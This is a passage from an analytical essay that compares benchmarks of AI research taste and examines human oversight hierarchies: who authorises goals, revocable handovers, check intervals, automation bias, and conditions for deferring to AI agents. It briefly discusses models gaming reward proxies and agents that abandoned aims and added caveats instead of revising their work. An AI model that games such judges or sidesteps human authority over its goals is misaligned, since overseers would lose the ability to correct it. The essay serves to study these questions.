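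Twelve models judged the proposals. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 92 per cent of the sound proposals on average, but also 74 per cent of the unsound ones. Approval under this prompt is weak evidence, since it raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 58 per cent to only 63 per cent.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong. Wrongful approvals fell to 20 per cent, but the models now approved only 36 per cent of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4, which had been the best judge under the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal. For most of the models, the stricter prompt led to more rejections without much improving their ability to tell good designs from bad. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and became a better judge overall.

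How strict the filter should be depends partly on its purpose. A laboratory with idle computers may prefer to run some bad studies rather than miss a good one, while a hospital would want a stricter filter. Ho and colleagues can measure how well a model separates good studies from bad ones, but no soundness score determines how many bad studies to accept for each good one.

Their labels have another weakness, because the original reviewers had read the full papers, and a striking result may have improved their opinion of the design. To check for this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Models still approved 65 per cent of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Ho and colleagues also planted flaws in proposals, and concluded from this and other checks that the models' optimism is real. The newest models in the study date from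 early 2026, and developers have released several stronger ones since.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste to include picking interesting problems, but tests only how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. In each of its eight tasks, the model is given a problem and designs a series of experiments, seeing each result before designing the next. Its score depends on what it finds. At least two human experts attempted each task, 24 in all, and the best attempt on each task set the standard.

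Efficient use of computing time serves as a proxy for experimental taste. If an expert needed 100 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 50, the model is credited with twice the expert's taste. This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months in the years before. Andy Hall and Andy Myers, who tested models on political science, report that it now exceeds the expert baseline.

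Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how high the models scored relative to the experts, regardless of how much computing they used. That ratio has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. An invented example shows how the two measures can diverge. Suppose an expert's score rises by five points each time she doubles her computing. A model that is always five points ahead of her needs half as much computing to match her score, so its multiplier is 2. If her score rises by only one point per doubling, the same lead gives a multiplier of 2⁵, or 32. So where extra experiments no longer help people much, a small improvement in a model's results can look like a huge gain in taste.

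Even so, this proxy is the hardest to satisfy with persuasive writing, because the score comes from experiments. It would suit proposal A well once the head had funded it, but it can't help her decide whether to fund it, since a model could run efficient experiments on a question that wasn't worth asking.

### Matching what a field went on to do

A test of question choice has to let the model choose, and its choices can be marked by comparing them with what human researchers did next. The traditional measure is citations. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* (2025) ranked papers by how quickly they gathered citations and tested whether models could predict the ranking. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. It uses citations to measure that impact, so the more cited of two papers counts as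 the better one.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare whole research communities instead of single papers. They collected the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from it. They then looked for the same ideas in papers published between January and August 2026. An AI judge broke each idea into parts, including its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and decided which parts matched.

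Published papers also rarely share whole ideas, so the human standard is how well the 2026 papers match one another. The models reached about 18 per cent of that level, and writing up to 17 times as many proposals barely helped. Most of the models were small or fast, so the figure may understate what the strongest models can do.

One objection to scoring AI proposals by whether they match human papers is that a good question nobody pursued counts as a miss. In 1850, a similar test of medical research would have rewarded a proposal on foul air, because that was the prevailing explanation of cholera. To address this objection, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers read 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which was which. For expected success, the reviewers gave AI proposals 47 out of 100 if they matched no human paper and 54 if they did, while human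 papers with no AI counterpart scored 72. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

That evidence is useful, but it cannot rule out the objection. Reviewers labelled 86 per cent of the AI proposals and 39 per cent of the human papers as AI-generated, so the review was only partly blind. The reviewers also belong to roughly the same community whose choices set the standard, so if the field undervalues a kind of question, they probably do too. Finally, expected success is a forecast, because nobody carried out the AI proposals.

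The matching score also tracked quality poorly. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings. They rated DeepSeek-V4-Flash highest of any model, close to the human papers, even though it matched very few human ideas.

### Competing with people who chose the question themselves

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with James Snyder, a leading political economist who was Hall's adviser. They showed 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of his papers and asked for new studies of cause and effect in American politics. The models produced more than 260 usable proposals. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing the source of either. They judged which design would answer its question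 more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, whereas almost every new model from January 2026 onwards beat him. Earlier models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, so it was hard to separate the policy's effect from whatever had led some states to adopt it. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance determines who is affected. But graders found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

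Hall and Myers add that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good. They wonder whether question quality is a meaningful concept in political science, or whether people value a question partly because a person chose it.

Low agreement between graders doesn't settle that. Suppose each grader independently prefers Snyder's question 65 per cent of the time, whichever pair she sees. Two graders will then agree on 54.5 per cent of pairs (0.65² + 0.35²), barely more than chance, yet the panel as a whole will clearly favour Snyder. So the graders might be responding to a real difference between his questions and the models'. That difference could be importance, or a trait of published papers that survives condensing. But in this example their verdicts contain no information about which of two particular questions is better, which is what the laboratory head needs to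 know.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "shadow evaluations", in which people who have worked on a research question for months judge AI agents' attempts to answer it. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both.

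Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data, and gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become fixed on one way of seeing the problem.

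The records of what the agents did are more convincing than the two rejections, because anyone can check in the logs that the budget went unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, along with the tiny sample and their own well-known scepticism about rapid AI progress. A reader also pointed out that the study tested a model together with the software that ran it, and that better software might fix some of the poor budgeting.

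### The tests compared

| Test | Stand-in for the truth | Who chose the question | Main result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Preferences of ten safety researchers | The test's designers, through prompts | Best model 60%, researchers 77% | Close and contested choices |
| Conceptual Reasoning Index | Expert ratings, consistency and some right answers | The test's designers | Best model 73.6, ceiling about 91 | Research proposals |
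| SoundnessBench | Reviewers' soundness scores | Authors of conference papers | Models approved 74% of unsound designs | Whether the question matters |
| TasteVal | Computing needed to match an expert | The test's designers | Multiplier doubles about every 3 months | Choice of problem |
| IdeaTaste | What the field published next | The model, sometimes within a set topic | 18% of the human level on ideas | Good questions that nobody pursued |
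| SnyderBench (Hall and Myers) | Comparison with one scholar's papers | The model | Better designs, weaker questions | Whether the studies would work |
| Shadow evaluations | Verdict of the original authors | The original authors | Authors rejected both papers | Anything beyond two cases |

Only two of the seven let a model choose what to study. Most of what researchers have measured as taste is therefore how models evaluate or execute questions they were given.

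### Is the gap between design and question choice real?

Hall and Myers found a clear gap between the models' research designs and their questions, but their comparison with Snyder's papers could have produced one even if the models were equally good at both. Many of those papers are decades old, and political scientists have since learned a good deal about separating cause from coincidence, so models trained on recent methods have an advantage in design. The papers are also highly cited, which means political scientists have already judged their questions important. The models' questions weren't filtered this way, because Hall and Myers used nearly all of them.

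Noise in the grading is a less satisfactory explanation. If graders picked the better question only 55 per cent of the time, a model would win 55 per cent of comparisons if its questions were always better and 45 per cent if they were always worse. Random disagreement can therefore hide a strength or a weakness by pushing scores towards half, but it can't push a score well below half.

Other tests don't show the same gap. Ho and colleagues found models poor at recognising bad designs, although recognising bad designs is a different skill from producing good ones, and they tested older models. Zhong and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite of Hall and Myers. They report that models find the directions a field is pursuing but fail to turn them into the concrete approaches it uses.

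Zhong and colleagues' figures support this less firmly than their paper suggests. Human papers match one another's problems far more often than one another's approaches, so any model will seem worse at approaches than at problems. The paper reports details for two models, each tested in four areas with four ways of instructing it. Measured against the human level, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further behind on approaches than on problems in 14 of the 16 combinations, but Llama 4 Scout fell further behind on problems in 11 of the 16.

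DeepSeek-V4-Flash could work on most of what the field worked on, but the experimenters also had to supply many of the directions. In automated research, the 2026 papers covered 200 distinct kinds of task. An equal number of the model's proposals covered 36 when it chose freely, and only 39 when it was given a list of the field's most popular tasks. The proposals covered 125 when the experimenters assigned each one a topic, and 192 when the model could also read earlier proposals.

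This is probably the best evidence that part of the gap is real, because counting tasks doesn't require anyone to judge which are worthwhile. It fits the earlier finding that ten hypotheses about materials from one model contained only about three distinct ideas. We would also expect it if models improve most where developers can check the results. But it comes from one fairly light model in one area, and it concerns the range of questions, not their quality, so a scholar who spent a decade on one excellent question would score badly.

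A fairer comparison of quality would use unpublished ideas from both humans and AI, which Hall and Myers say they would like to try with Snyder. If the proposals had the same format and the same graders judged both questions and designs, old methods and fame would no longer distort the result. Someone should then run some of the studies. Zhong and colleagues cite experiments by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which AI-written ideas initially had an advantage over human ones, but the advantage narrowed once people carried the ideas out. Running a study would show whether its design worked and what it found, but researchers would still disagree about how much the findings were worth.

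### Training on the proxies

No one has reported that the models behind these results were trained to do well on these tests. Developers may start training models to do so, because a good measure of taste is an obvious thing to train on. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. A proxy that tracks quality among proposals people wrote for other reasons may stop tracking it among proposals a model wrote to score well.

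There is already a small sign that models learn crude rules from examples of expert preferences. When Baig and colleagues showed some models examples of researchers' earlier choices, scores improved for only some of those models, and the models' explanations often relied on rules such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training on thousands of such choices could teach the same rules more thoroughly. Baig and colleagues recommend using their test to evaluate training methods but not for training.

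Training a model on reviewer scores would probably improve presentation first, since it is the easiest thing to change. The AI proposals in IdeaTaste trailed human papers by only 4 points on presentation but by 20 on expected success. Chen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in literary translation, where models that revised their own drafts improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original. A generator trained to score well with a soundness judge might learn to describe a control group convincingly before it learned to choose the right one.

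According to *TIGER* (2026), *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trains a judge on citation counts and then uses it as a reward model for generating ideas. The generator therefore learns to write ideas that resemble highly cited papers. This may be a good way to find popular topics, but popularity is a doubtful guide to merit. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviewers' scores for accepted papers had almost no correlation with later citations, so a model trained on either measure would learn little about the other.

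Later publication also becomes a less reliable measure when models influence what researchers study. If many laboratories ask the same few models what to work on, the next year's papers will contain the models' suggestions, and proposals will match papers more closely even if nobody's taste has improved. Zhong and colleagues plan to keep scoring new proposals against future papers, which prevents a model from memorising the answers but doesn't keep the papers independent of the models.

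Computing efficiency should hold up better as a training target, since a model can't make an experiment succeed by arguing well. Its likely failure is narrower, in that training would favour problems that have a numerical score and return results quickly. A model might become very good at these while learning nothing about when to leave them. Consistency is easier to satisfy without any gain in judgement. For example, a model that answers "50 per cent" to every question passes the test of never giving "A and B" a higher probability than A.

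The shadow evaluations are safer from this kind of pressure because they are slow and expensive and each one uses up an unpublished paper, so nobody could run enough of them to train a model directly. A developer could train a cheaper judge to imitate the original authors' verdicts, but that judge would be another proxy, and it might learn to rate more highly whatever approach the authors happened to take.

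*TIGER* avoids some of these problems by modelling only what each researcher favours, which is easier than judging which research is worth doing. It trains a separate reward model on each researcher's own ratings of ideas, then uses that model to generate ideas the researcher would like. Such a model could save the laboratory head a great deal of reading. But as it got better at predicting her preferences, it would become less likely to show her a proposal that changed her mind.

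## What people must decide at the top of an oversight hierarchy

Every test of research taste so far takes its standard from people, through their ratings, their publications or their best attempts. This seems to be a reason to keep a person "in the loop", a phrase that covers very different arrangements. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition that requires only human input "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the person might set the goal, approve a plan, watch the system work or investigate after an accident, and sees different information in each position. Someone who approves a plan, for example, can't catch a faulty command the system issues while carrying it out.

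### Evidence, authority and answerability

When the laboratory head chooses between proposals A and B, she could be doing any of three jobs as the human in the loop. She could supply evidence about quality, such as by noticing that A's sample is too small. She could authorise the goal, by exercising her right to decide what the laboratory is trying to achieve. Or she could answer for the result, by explaining the decision to the people it affects and bearing the consequences if it was bad. The same person often does all three, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose that an AI system judged research better than anyone at the laboratory, and that the head somehow knew this.

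The system could then take over supplying most of the evidence. Her opinion of A's statistics would add little, and she might do harm by overruling the system at the wrong moments. She would still have some information the system lacked, such as a private remark by one of B's researchers about leaving, but she could add that to the evidence it uses.

Better judgement doesn't obviously qualify the system to authorise the goal. A consultant may understand a charity's work better than its trustees do, but she can't change the charity's purposes without persuading the trustees.

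The system also could not easily answer for the result. An Air Canada chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. A more accurate chatbot would have made fewer mistakes, but it would still have had no money to pay for them. The responsible party need not be human, since companies also pay damages. A legislature could even require AI systems to carry insurance. That insurance would compensate victims, but they might still want to know who decided to use the system and why.

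### The argument that people must authorise the goal

Junjie Li and colleagues defend a permanent human role in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, the paper whose Proposition 1 concerns monitors that read only a system's own record. They call whoever may set or revise a system's goal its principal, and the people whose interests it should serve its beneficiaries. These can differ, as when a hospital's board sets goals on behalf of patients. Their case for human authorisation comes down to four steps:

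1. The AI system exists to serve human purposes.
2. On open-ended tasks, the standard for doing well derives from those purposes.
3. Judging accurately what would meet a standard does not confer the right to set it.
4. However well the system judges, then, the authority to set and revise the standard remains with people or their institutions.

This differs from Proposition 1, which is about missing information that a sensor or database might supply. An AI system could also help clarify what the head already wants, perhaps by interviewing her. But changing the laboratory's purpose is an act, like signing a contract, and it takes effect only if the institution's rules authorise the person to do it.

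The first step mainly limits the argument's scope. Li and colleagues explicitly consider only systems that serve human purposes, so their conclusion partly follows from that choice. It leaves open whether people should build any other kind.

A realist about value would reject the second step. If some questions are worth answering whatever anyone wants, the standard for a good research agenda doesn't come from the laboratory's purposes, and those purposes may be mistaken. But the realist could still accept the conclusion, because it depends mainly on the third step. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) calls the inference that somebody who knows best should therefore be in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may not give a blood transfusion to a competent adult who refuses it, even if she is certainly right that the patient needs one.

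Joseph Raz's theory of authority is a serious challenge to the third step. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following his directives than by deciding for herself. By this test, an AI system that judged research better than the head could have authority over her because of its accuracy. Raz later made it explicit that authority extends only to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself, which is true of the dose of a drug but probably not of the choice of a spouse.

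A laboratory's purpose seems to lie somewhere between the two. If its owners are spending their own money to satisfy their curiosity, it matters a good deal that they make the decisions themselves. If the laboratory is meant to protect the public from dangerous AI systems, the public may care much more about getting the right answer than about who decides. The third step is therefore plausible but disputable, and it is weakest where a mistake would hurt people who had no say in the decision.

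### Authorising a permanent handover

Suppose the owners vote to let an AI system set the laboratory's priorities for ever, with no power to take the decision back. People have authorised the system's goals, because the chain of authority starts with the owners, but nobody can change those goals later. This arrangement would fail Li and colleagues' requirement that people keep the authority to revise goals as well as to establish them. But the four steps don't explain what would be wrong with it, because they show that somebody must authorise a handover and leave open whether that authorisation can be irrevocable.

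John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, since freedom is the reason for respecting their choices. People do, however, bind the future through constitutions and charitable trusts. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left money to campaign against slavery. By the time the highest court of Massachusetts ruled on his will in 1867, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery, and the court redirected the money to help freed people. The trust's objective had outlasted its purpose, a failure that Chen and colleagues call frame lock-in, but a court had the authority to revise it.

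After a permanent handover, the AI system might revise its own objective wisely, but if it didn't, nobody would have the court's right to step in. This is a good practical reason to keep handovers revocable, even if Raz is right about authority.

### Which people count

The argument also doesn't identify the people whose authorisation matters. Li and colleagues leave the legitimacy of the principal's standard for society to judge. In the head's case, the owners, the researchers and the public could all claim a say, and they might disagree about A, B and some third proposal, C:

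| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | A | B | C |
| Researchers | B | C | A |
| Public representatives | C | A | B |

Three groups can rank three options so that two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. If the groups vote first between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If they vote first between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the winner.

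Somebody must also have decided that these three groups get a vote. The groups can't settle that by voting, because they would first need a list of voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. It resembles the regress of verifiers, with authority in place of evidence. Unlike a regress of evidence, though, a regress of authority can end in a rule that people simply accept. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal system's chain of authority ends in such a rule, which officials accept and use. He compared doubting whether that rule is valid to doubting whether the standard metre bar in Paris was really a metre long.

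A verifier can be inaccurate even if everyone accepts it. But if everyone at the laboratory accepts that the five owners have the final say, then they do have it there. Their decision may still be unfair to people outside the laboratory, who never accepted the owners' authority.

### Five tiers of task

Li and colleagues don't want people to check everything. They grade tasks by how easily someone can verify the output, how long and irreversible the work is, how contested the goal is, and how much formal accountability the decision carries. This gives five tiers:

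| Tier | Examples | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Proof checking, reconciling payments | Reviewing the specification and the verifier beforehand |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Recommendations, sorting content | Designing audits and supplying trusted labels |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Long-running agents, autonomous driving | Checking at intervals and before irreversible actions |
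| 4. Goal-generating | Research agendas, policy goals, curricula | Setting and revising the goal, with AI as adviser |
| 5. Formally accountable | Medical sign-off, court judgments | Giving a final signature where the rules require one |

Li and colleagues list verifiability as "n/a" for the fourth tier because the goal a verifier would check against is still under discussion. Someone can evaluate proposed goals, as an adviser can criticise a draft policy, but evaluating a proposal is not the same as adopting it.

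The tiers describe needs for oversight, and a single task can belong to several. Calculating A's statistical power belongs in the first tier. If AI agents then run A's experiments for six months, that work belongs in the third. Deciding whether the laboratory exists to make dependable tools or to change how the field thinks belongs in the fourth. A laboratory whose charter had already settled that question would have much less fourth-tier work. The grades are themselves judgements, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so two people could disagree about whether a goal is contested.

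### How often to check, and what the formula leaves out

For long tasks in the third tier, Li and colleagues offer a formula for spacing the checks. Let p be the lowest probability that a step is correct, given that every earlier step was. The probability that L steps in a row are all correct is then at least p^L. If τ is the probability that the designer wants to guarantee before each check, the longest stretch allowed between checks is

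L* = ⌊ln τ ÷ ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With steps that are 95 per cent reliable and a target of 50 per cent, ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.95 is about 13.5, so the system may take at most 13 steps between checks. Raising the reliability of each step to 99 per cent allows 68. Keeping 95 per cent reliability but asking for a 90 per cent guarantee allows only two.

Current practice is in roughly the same range. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The similarity may be a coincidence, because a "step" can mean a single command in one system and a whole cycle of editing and testing in another.

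The result depends heavily on how good the checks are. Suppose a task has 100 steps and eight checks, and each check corrects 99 per cent of errors. The probability that at least one check leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8 per cent. If each check corrects only 80 per cent, that limit rises to 56 per cent.

The formula doesn't apply to setting goals, because p is the probability that a step is correct by some standard, and in the fourth tier people are still choosing the standard. It can mislead anyone who uses it to decide when to reconsider a goal. As p approaches 1, L* grows without limit, so by the formula a system that carried out proposal A perfectly would never need a check, even if A had become pointless because developers had stopped building the kind of model it studies. How often people should reconsider a question depends on how fast the world changes and how much is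 lost by pursuing a stale question, and the formula includes neither.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

Involving a person may not help, even where she is supposed to supply evidence. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together performed the same task. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. That gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

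The average hides a pattern that matters more. Combinations beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI system, and fell 0.54 short of the AI system when it was better than people. One set of experiments by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues illustrates both cases:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
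| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own opinion over an AI system's. If so, human review will help least where AI systems judge better than people, which is also where the head of the hierarchy would be tempted to rely on them.

When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect in either direction, as Recchia and colleagues note. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering 420 papers on generative AI, found the earlier pattern again. In the experiments that also tested the AI system alone, human-AI combinations performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The researchers audited 30 papers at each stage and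 had an agent from a different model family audit more. The researchers warn that agreement between the two agents doesn't establish accuracy, so the new estimate has some of the same uncertainty as any result checked by a chain of verifiers.

The experiments may also have made collaboration look worse than it could be. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the original result and found that participants were told how their decisions had turned out in only ten. Among experiments in which the AI system explained its advice, combinations tended to beat the better partner by 0.30 standard deviations with such feedback and to fall short by 0.31 without it. None of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so something else may explain the difference. If feedback does explain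 it, the head's work with her AI system is likely to suffer, because she gets plenty of explanation but will never learn whether B would have done better.

All of these experiments tested how well people can provide evidence about quality. The experimenters chose the task and the standard for good performance. Someone who is bad at detecting fake reviews may still be entitled to decide whether a website should remove them.

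### Automation bias and too much to review

One difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers simulated the AI system and made it wrong unusually often, so these figures don't apply directly to clinics.

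Sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, then showed them an AI system's answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But some physicians had started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one. When they judged that none of the citations supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The difference is large, though the numbers are small. A recommendation to fund A that cites forty papers might well have the same effect on the head.

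Reviewers can also run out of time. If AI agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 104 people working eight-hour days. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people who approve a long series of requests stop paying close attention, and that relying on AI erodes the skills they need to oversee it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, because operators of automated plants get less practice but still have to handle the hardest cases.

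### What makes a sign-off more than a formality

The laboratory can keep human review, but review is one more stage of the process, and somebody has to measure its error rate. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for assessing AI agents before companies deploy them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure. Systems with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison from that work in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, but one needed 39.2 per cent human review to reach the same reliability target and the other needed 29.6 per cent.

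*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing AI agents when the queue exceeds it. It also recommends planting known errors in the work reviewers check, so that a laboratory can measure how well they catch them. However, the people who plant these errors will tend to choose mistakes that people can imagine. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A reviewer could therefore find every planted error and still miss most of the real ones.

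Li and colleagues say that whoever signs needs adequate evidence, time and powers. The evidence is often missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83 per cent came with their code, but only 38 per cent with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A reviewer also needs the power to reject the recommendation, pause the work and withdraw the system's access. Without these powers she may become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she could not control.

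The head should also form a view before she reads the recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. She could write down how much she values importance against tractability, seal the note, and compare it afterwards with the weighting in the system's report. If the two differ, she needs to check whether she has learned something from the report or been persuaded to abandon her own aims.

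### Who certifies an idealised judge?

If ordinary human judgement is this unreliable, perhaps the top of the hierarchy should be human judgement at its best. John Rawls describes one version of this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person begins with judgements she holds confidently and principles that seem to explain them. Where they conflict, she revises one or the other until they fit together. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium.

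The head might start from the principle that importance deserves 70 per cent of the weight, then notice that this would have led her to fund an ambitious plan with no workable method, which she is sure would have been a mistake. She could lower that weight or require a minimum level of tractability. An AI system could help by searching her past decisions for other conflicts with her principles.

Judgements that fit together are still only weakly guaranteed to be right. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that some people would settle on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that red is due after a run of black. Losses at a casino will eventually correct that belief, but nothing similar corrects a judgement about how much weight each consideration should get. Two careful people could also start from different judgements and reach different equilibria.

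Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition goes further. In 2004 he proposed that a superintelligent AI system should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere, that is, broadly agree. For example, if a man asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to get the diamond. HCH, by contrast, uses many copies of the person at the top of the hierarchy as she is now.

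The proposal would help with factual mistakes like the one about the boxes. For anything else, somebody has to specify the improvements. Suppose the head would favour A if she read the practical literature first, and B if she read the theory first. Then there is no single opinion that she would hold if she knew more, and the person who sets the reading order determines which option she favours.

It is also unclear who could certify that the extrapolation had gone well. The present head lacks the knowledge the idealised one is supposed to have. The idealised head would presumably approve of herself, but so might a badly made version. Another AI system could check the extrapolation, but it would need checking too, as in the verifier chain. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), discusses letting people review an AI system's plans before it acts on them. That could prevent an obvious disaster,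 but the reviewers would also lack the idealised head's knowledge, and they might veto real improvements that looked strange to them.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why an idealised opinion should count for more than an actual one. A realist can easily answer that better-informed people are more likely to find a truth that doesn't depend on them. If value depends on people's responses, as response-dependence holds, it is less clear why hypothetical responses should outrank actual ones. The best answer may be that the head of the hierarchy wants to decide with full information. But then the idealised verdict has authority only because an actual person endorses the procedure that produced it.

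Medicine already separates predicting a decision from making one. When a patient is unconscious, relatives often decide by asking what he would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted patients' choices correctly 68 per cent of the time, and an AI system might do better. But a doctor has to ask a patient who is awake and competent, even if she is sure what he will say. The head of an oversight hierarchy can also be asked, so a good prediction of her considered view is useful advice to her but doesn't replace her decision.

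### Clymer's conditions for deferring to AI

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer sets a more practical standard. He argues that AI agents would do a piece of work more safely than the people who would otherwise do it if the agents meet two conditions. The capability condition is that the agents are more capable than those people at everything the work involves. The trust condition is that the agents are about as safe as they appear in tests, and stay that way until the work is finished.

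To test capability, developers could work alongside the agents for months, or remove recent research from a model's training data and see whether it could rediscover the results. Clymer expects trust to be harder to establish, and offers four kinds of argument for it:

- The agents are roughly aligned, are not faking it, and will maintain their own alignment.
- Automated controls would stop them from doing serious harm even if they were not aligned.
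- AI systems have already done so much research, under human control, on whether to defer that more human-supervised work would barely change the answer.
- The agents have incentives to behave as safely as people would.

Comparing the agents with real people is fair, since human overseers also leak secrets, make mistakes and tire of alarms. It also makes the demand for proof easier to meet, because the agents need only do better than human overseers. But some of the supporting conditions are strict. For the agents to check one another's behaviour, their failures must be no more correlated with each other than with human failures, which is hard to achieve with copies of one model. The rediscovery test, like IdeaTaste, would also reward a system for matching what researchers had chosen to do.

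Clymer considers the objection that deferring to AI agents is like hiring a recruiter to hire a recruiter to find a project manager. He replies that the agents will have all the skills and context that people have, so it is more like handing a project to one's best colleagues. This reply is reasonable for skilled work but less helpful for choosing the laboratory's purpose, where "more capable" has no clear meaning until somebody says what would count as success. Clymer's conditions specify when a handover would improve safety, but the developer still has to decide to make it, and somebody has to have put the developer in a position to decide.

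### Who sets the priorities at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies furthest along in automating their own research say that people still choose its direction. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities", and that people also choose which ideas and findings to follow up and have the final say on expanding, halting or releasing a system. These roles include both supplying evidence and authorising goals. Fortune (2026) repeated the statement in an article about how quickly agents were taking over other work. It reported that some internal teams no longer held office hours because agents handled most of the troubleshooting.

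Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a similar division of work in engineering, where people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Anthropic also argues that even if its model Claude never acquires good research taste, each person who sets direction will steer far more work than before. If so, a poor choice of direction will also waste more work.

These are the companies' own accounts, and they don't show how closely anyone examines a proposal before approving it. Bowkis and colleagues expect the people in a largely automated research programme to end up much like a funding body, which allocates resources and judges results without doing the research. Such a body can have full authority over work it knows little about.

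Some people at these companies don't expect the present division of labour to last. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that people had always had to come up with the ideas that went back into the technology. He predicted that by the end of 2028, it would more likely than not be possible to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and have it do so without further help. The person giving that instruction would still authorise the goal in a limited sense, but the system would choose the standard unless she specified what she meant by "better".

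### What the laboratory head can delegate

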